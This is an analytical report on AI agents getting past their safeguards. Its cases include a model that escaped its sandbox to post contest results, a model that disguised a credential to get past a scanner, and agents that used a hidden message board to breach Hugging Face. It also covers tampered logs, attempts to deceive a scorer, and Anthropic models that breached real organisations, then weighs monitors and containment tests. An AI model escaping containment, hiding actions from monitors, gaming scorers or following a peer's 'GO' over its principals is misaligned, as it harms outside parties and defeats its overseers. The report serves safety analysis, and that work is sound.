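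One failure came in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a flaw in it, found one and posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier.

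OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and several later records cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also built on it when another company evaluated that model on the same contest. This leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, and a more dangerous discovery would have spread the same way.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked a login credential, the model disguised the credential and stated that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A filter that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

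OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, because its models had remembered them less well as tasks went on. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The user, who wants the task finished, can then let the work continue if the alarm seems false.

To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That judgement is debatable, because a reviewer who graded the actions by the damage they could have done might rate some of them higher. In one case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computers. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on its machine,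 and the command failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Limited access let the company find the problems and withdraw the model before any customer had it.

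But the first gate had also let the model through without properly testing its new ability to work for hours or days. OpenAI knew about this ability before internal use, and it acknowledges that tests meant for shorter tasks may miss what such a model does. The escape took an hour, so a half-day trial in a copy of the real sandbox, with a task that tempted the model to make a forbidden submission, would have had a fair chance of finding it. The credential trick was harder to foresee because it depended on an unusual opportunity. Gradual deployment worked as a second line of defence here, which is a good reason to keep it, but the first gate should still have been stronger.

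### How the Hugging Face incident developed

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability evaluation, but the behaviour behind it first appeared in training two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, on 8 May, had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated left notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May they had reached the internet through it.

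OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Runs continued, and the leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Network scanning, traced to a hacking evaluation that used the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
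| 5 July | Agents with administrator access to the package service, found after an outage | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the known routes blocked | Restarted the hacking evaluations |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Investigated, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites people familiar with the matter who thought a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks.

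Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion on its systems by 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI, which was running the test, to trace it to its own agents.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days on site. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

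Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to build a working attack, but some of the flaws may not be exploitable. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The first explanation of the motive was incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers without solving the tasks. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they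 looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the motive. The evaluation also failed as a measurement, because an agent could have passed a task with an answer it had not worked out itself. Anyone using these scores at a gate would have had to read the records behind them.

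Even those records were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the outside team acknowledges that it could have missed subtler tampering. A reviewer should assume that an agent that can escape its sandbox may also be able to change what the sandbox records.

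Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although their reasoning showed they knew it was outside their task. Some others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In one exchange quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". An alignment test with a single agent can't detect this willingness to treat a peer's message as permission.

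The investigation also had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, the week when many of the key events occurred. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from that week. The account of the warning signs in May and June therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned repairs, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves.

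### Why the restart failed

The restart on 7 July was a gate decision that relied on a repair to the package service. Three attempts to reach the outside through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. The first successful attempt came about 35 hours later, so the repaired service would have passed a quick retest.

The repair also left the research model unchanged. The model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and training had rewarded some of the agents for using them. OpenAI later found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during one of its training runs. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages, but the agents soon found another way to leave new ones. Staff needed to test the repaired environment with the same model that had bypassed its restrictions.

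OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation because a capability test has to run without the classifiers that block hacking. Monitoring without blocking doesn't lower the score, but OpenAI was not monitoring agents' reasoning during these evaluations either. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported as its main finding that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI explained that it had prioritized internal deployment and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, but that priority made sense only as long as the sandboxes contained the models being tested.

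*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to customers' traffic, and that the growing problems in training were not well hidden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely concedes this. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

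The decision of 27 June was poor even on the information available that day. Responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a forbidden channel and using it to move through the network. The run could have waited while they found out how far the agents had got.

### Replaying the incident with new monitors

OpenAI later fed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* dates OpenAI's account to 29 October.

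The 30 hours probably began with an escape on the night of 9 July. The technical report dates the first internet access after the restart to the beginning of 8 July, more than three days before the breach, so some forbidden activity may have happened well before the alert.

The replay is also an easy test, because during its investigation OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert, and in June they let the run continue after receiving one.

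The September incident that led OpenAI to pause training is better evidence. The monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a single case, but OpenAI could not have tuned the monitors to it beforehand.

Monitoring also has to be frequent enough. For frontier RL runs, an AI reviewer examines an agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn could leave a long gap between reviews, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

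### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and other cases

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

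Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August). A halt should have a stated condition for ending. Since the evaluations had been set up wrongly, a sensible condition would be that before every run, someone who did not build the test confirms that it cannot reach a real target. Until the tests resume, the developer has less evidence about hacking ability for its next gate.

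Axios reports that Meta has also described models escaping from sandboxes in internal testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others by Mythos 5. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving several large developers' agents, including sandbox escapes, faked results and actions that users had not wanted. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company's sandbox, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the counts without knowing how many tests the developers ran.

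METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would have filled two of the largest gaps in the Hugging Face investigation.

### A gate for the test itself

A test hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability also prompts the model to use it. In a case Anthropic described in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message back. Business Standard reports that the model did so, which completed the test, and then took further, unrequested steps to reach the wider internet.

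The expected-loss example for Larch was based on the assumption that testing is harmless. Testing first had an expected loss of 7.14, compared with 10 for holding the model back. If the test itself has a 0.5% chance of causing the full 1,000 of harm, its expected loss rises by 5 to 12.14, and holding becomes the better choice. In that example, testing is worthwhile only if this chance is below about 0.29%. A developer should therefore approve a dangerous test the same way it approves a new stage.

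The incidents suggest an order for doing so, though they support some steps better than others:

| Step | What the reports support | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Check containment first | OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents got out through a connected service | A wider attack beforehand would have found this particular flaw |
| Begin with weaker checkpoints and shorter runs | Probing increased during training, and agents that reasoned for longer joined the message board more often | A weaker checkpoint gives enough warning about a stronger one |
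| Widen access in steps | OpenAI now restores work one workload at a time | Small trials would have limited the July attack |
| Fix stopping conditions beforehand | Staff saw serious warning signs in June and continued | Staff would have obeyed a written rule |

None of the agents in July had a direct internet connection, so the containment check has to cover every service the sandbox can reach. In OpenAI's September exercise, its agents attacked the research environment and found several ways out, which is good evidence that such checks find real flaws. But the attacking model can escape too, so the developer could begin with an older model and put decoys outside the first barrier, with a second barrier behind them that doesn't depend on the same software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment and that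 researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Passing this check should therefore permit only the next small step.

Weaker checkpoints are useful for warning of behaviors that develop gradually, but less so for sudden changes. In the NanoGPT case, the long-running model got past a barrier where its predecessors had stopped. The developer can also start the strongest checkpoint with little reasoning time and increase it gradually, which tests that model directly while limiting how long it can search for a way out.

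Small trials can miss behavior that one agent starts and others copy. Suppose each copy of Larch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a forbidden message board. A trial of ten copies would have only about a 1% chance of revealing this, and the developer would need about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance. In July, a single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Testing whether agents join an existing board would be easier. The developer could plant one in a sealed environment and see how many of ten copies use it. In the real test, each copy should also have its own package service, so that one agent's discovery can't spread to the others.

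For Larch, the stopping conditions might be any contact with an outside address, any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated, and any new administrator account. One confirmed event would stop every copy, and the team running the test could not waive the rule. A developer can stop every copy only if it knows what is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company.

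The developer should also give agents an acceptable way to give up. To detect the next increase in ability, a test needs some tasks that current models can't solve, so the developer can't remove them all. But the instructions and scoring could reward an agent for reporting that a task seems impossible. OpenAI is training its models to report this. It also found that its production instructions and tools could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Before using such instructions in a capability test, the developer would have to check that they don't also lower the score on solvable tasks.

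If the developer can't contain the test well enough, it can leave the ability unmeasured and treat the model as having it. This may delay a safe model by months, but in the meantime the developer can run easier exercises and improve the sandbox before trying the hard ones.
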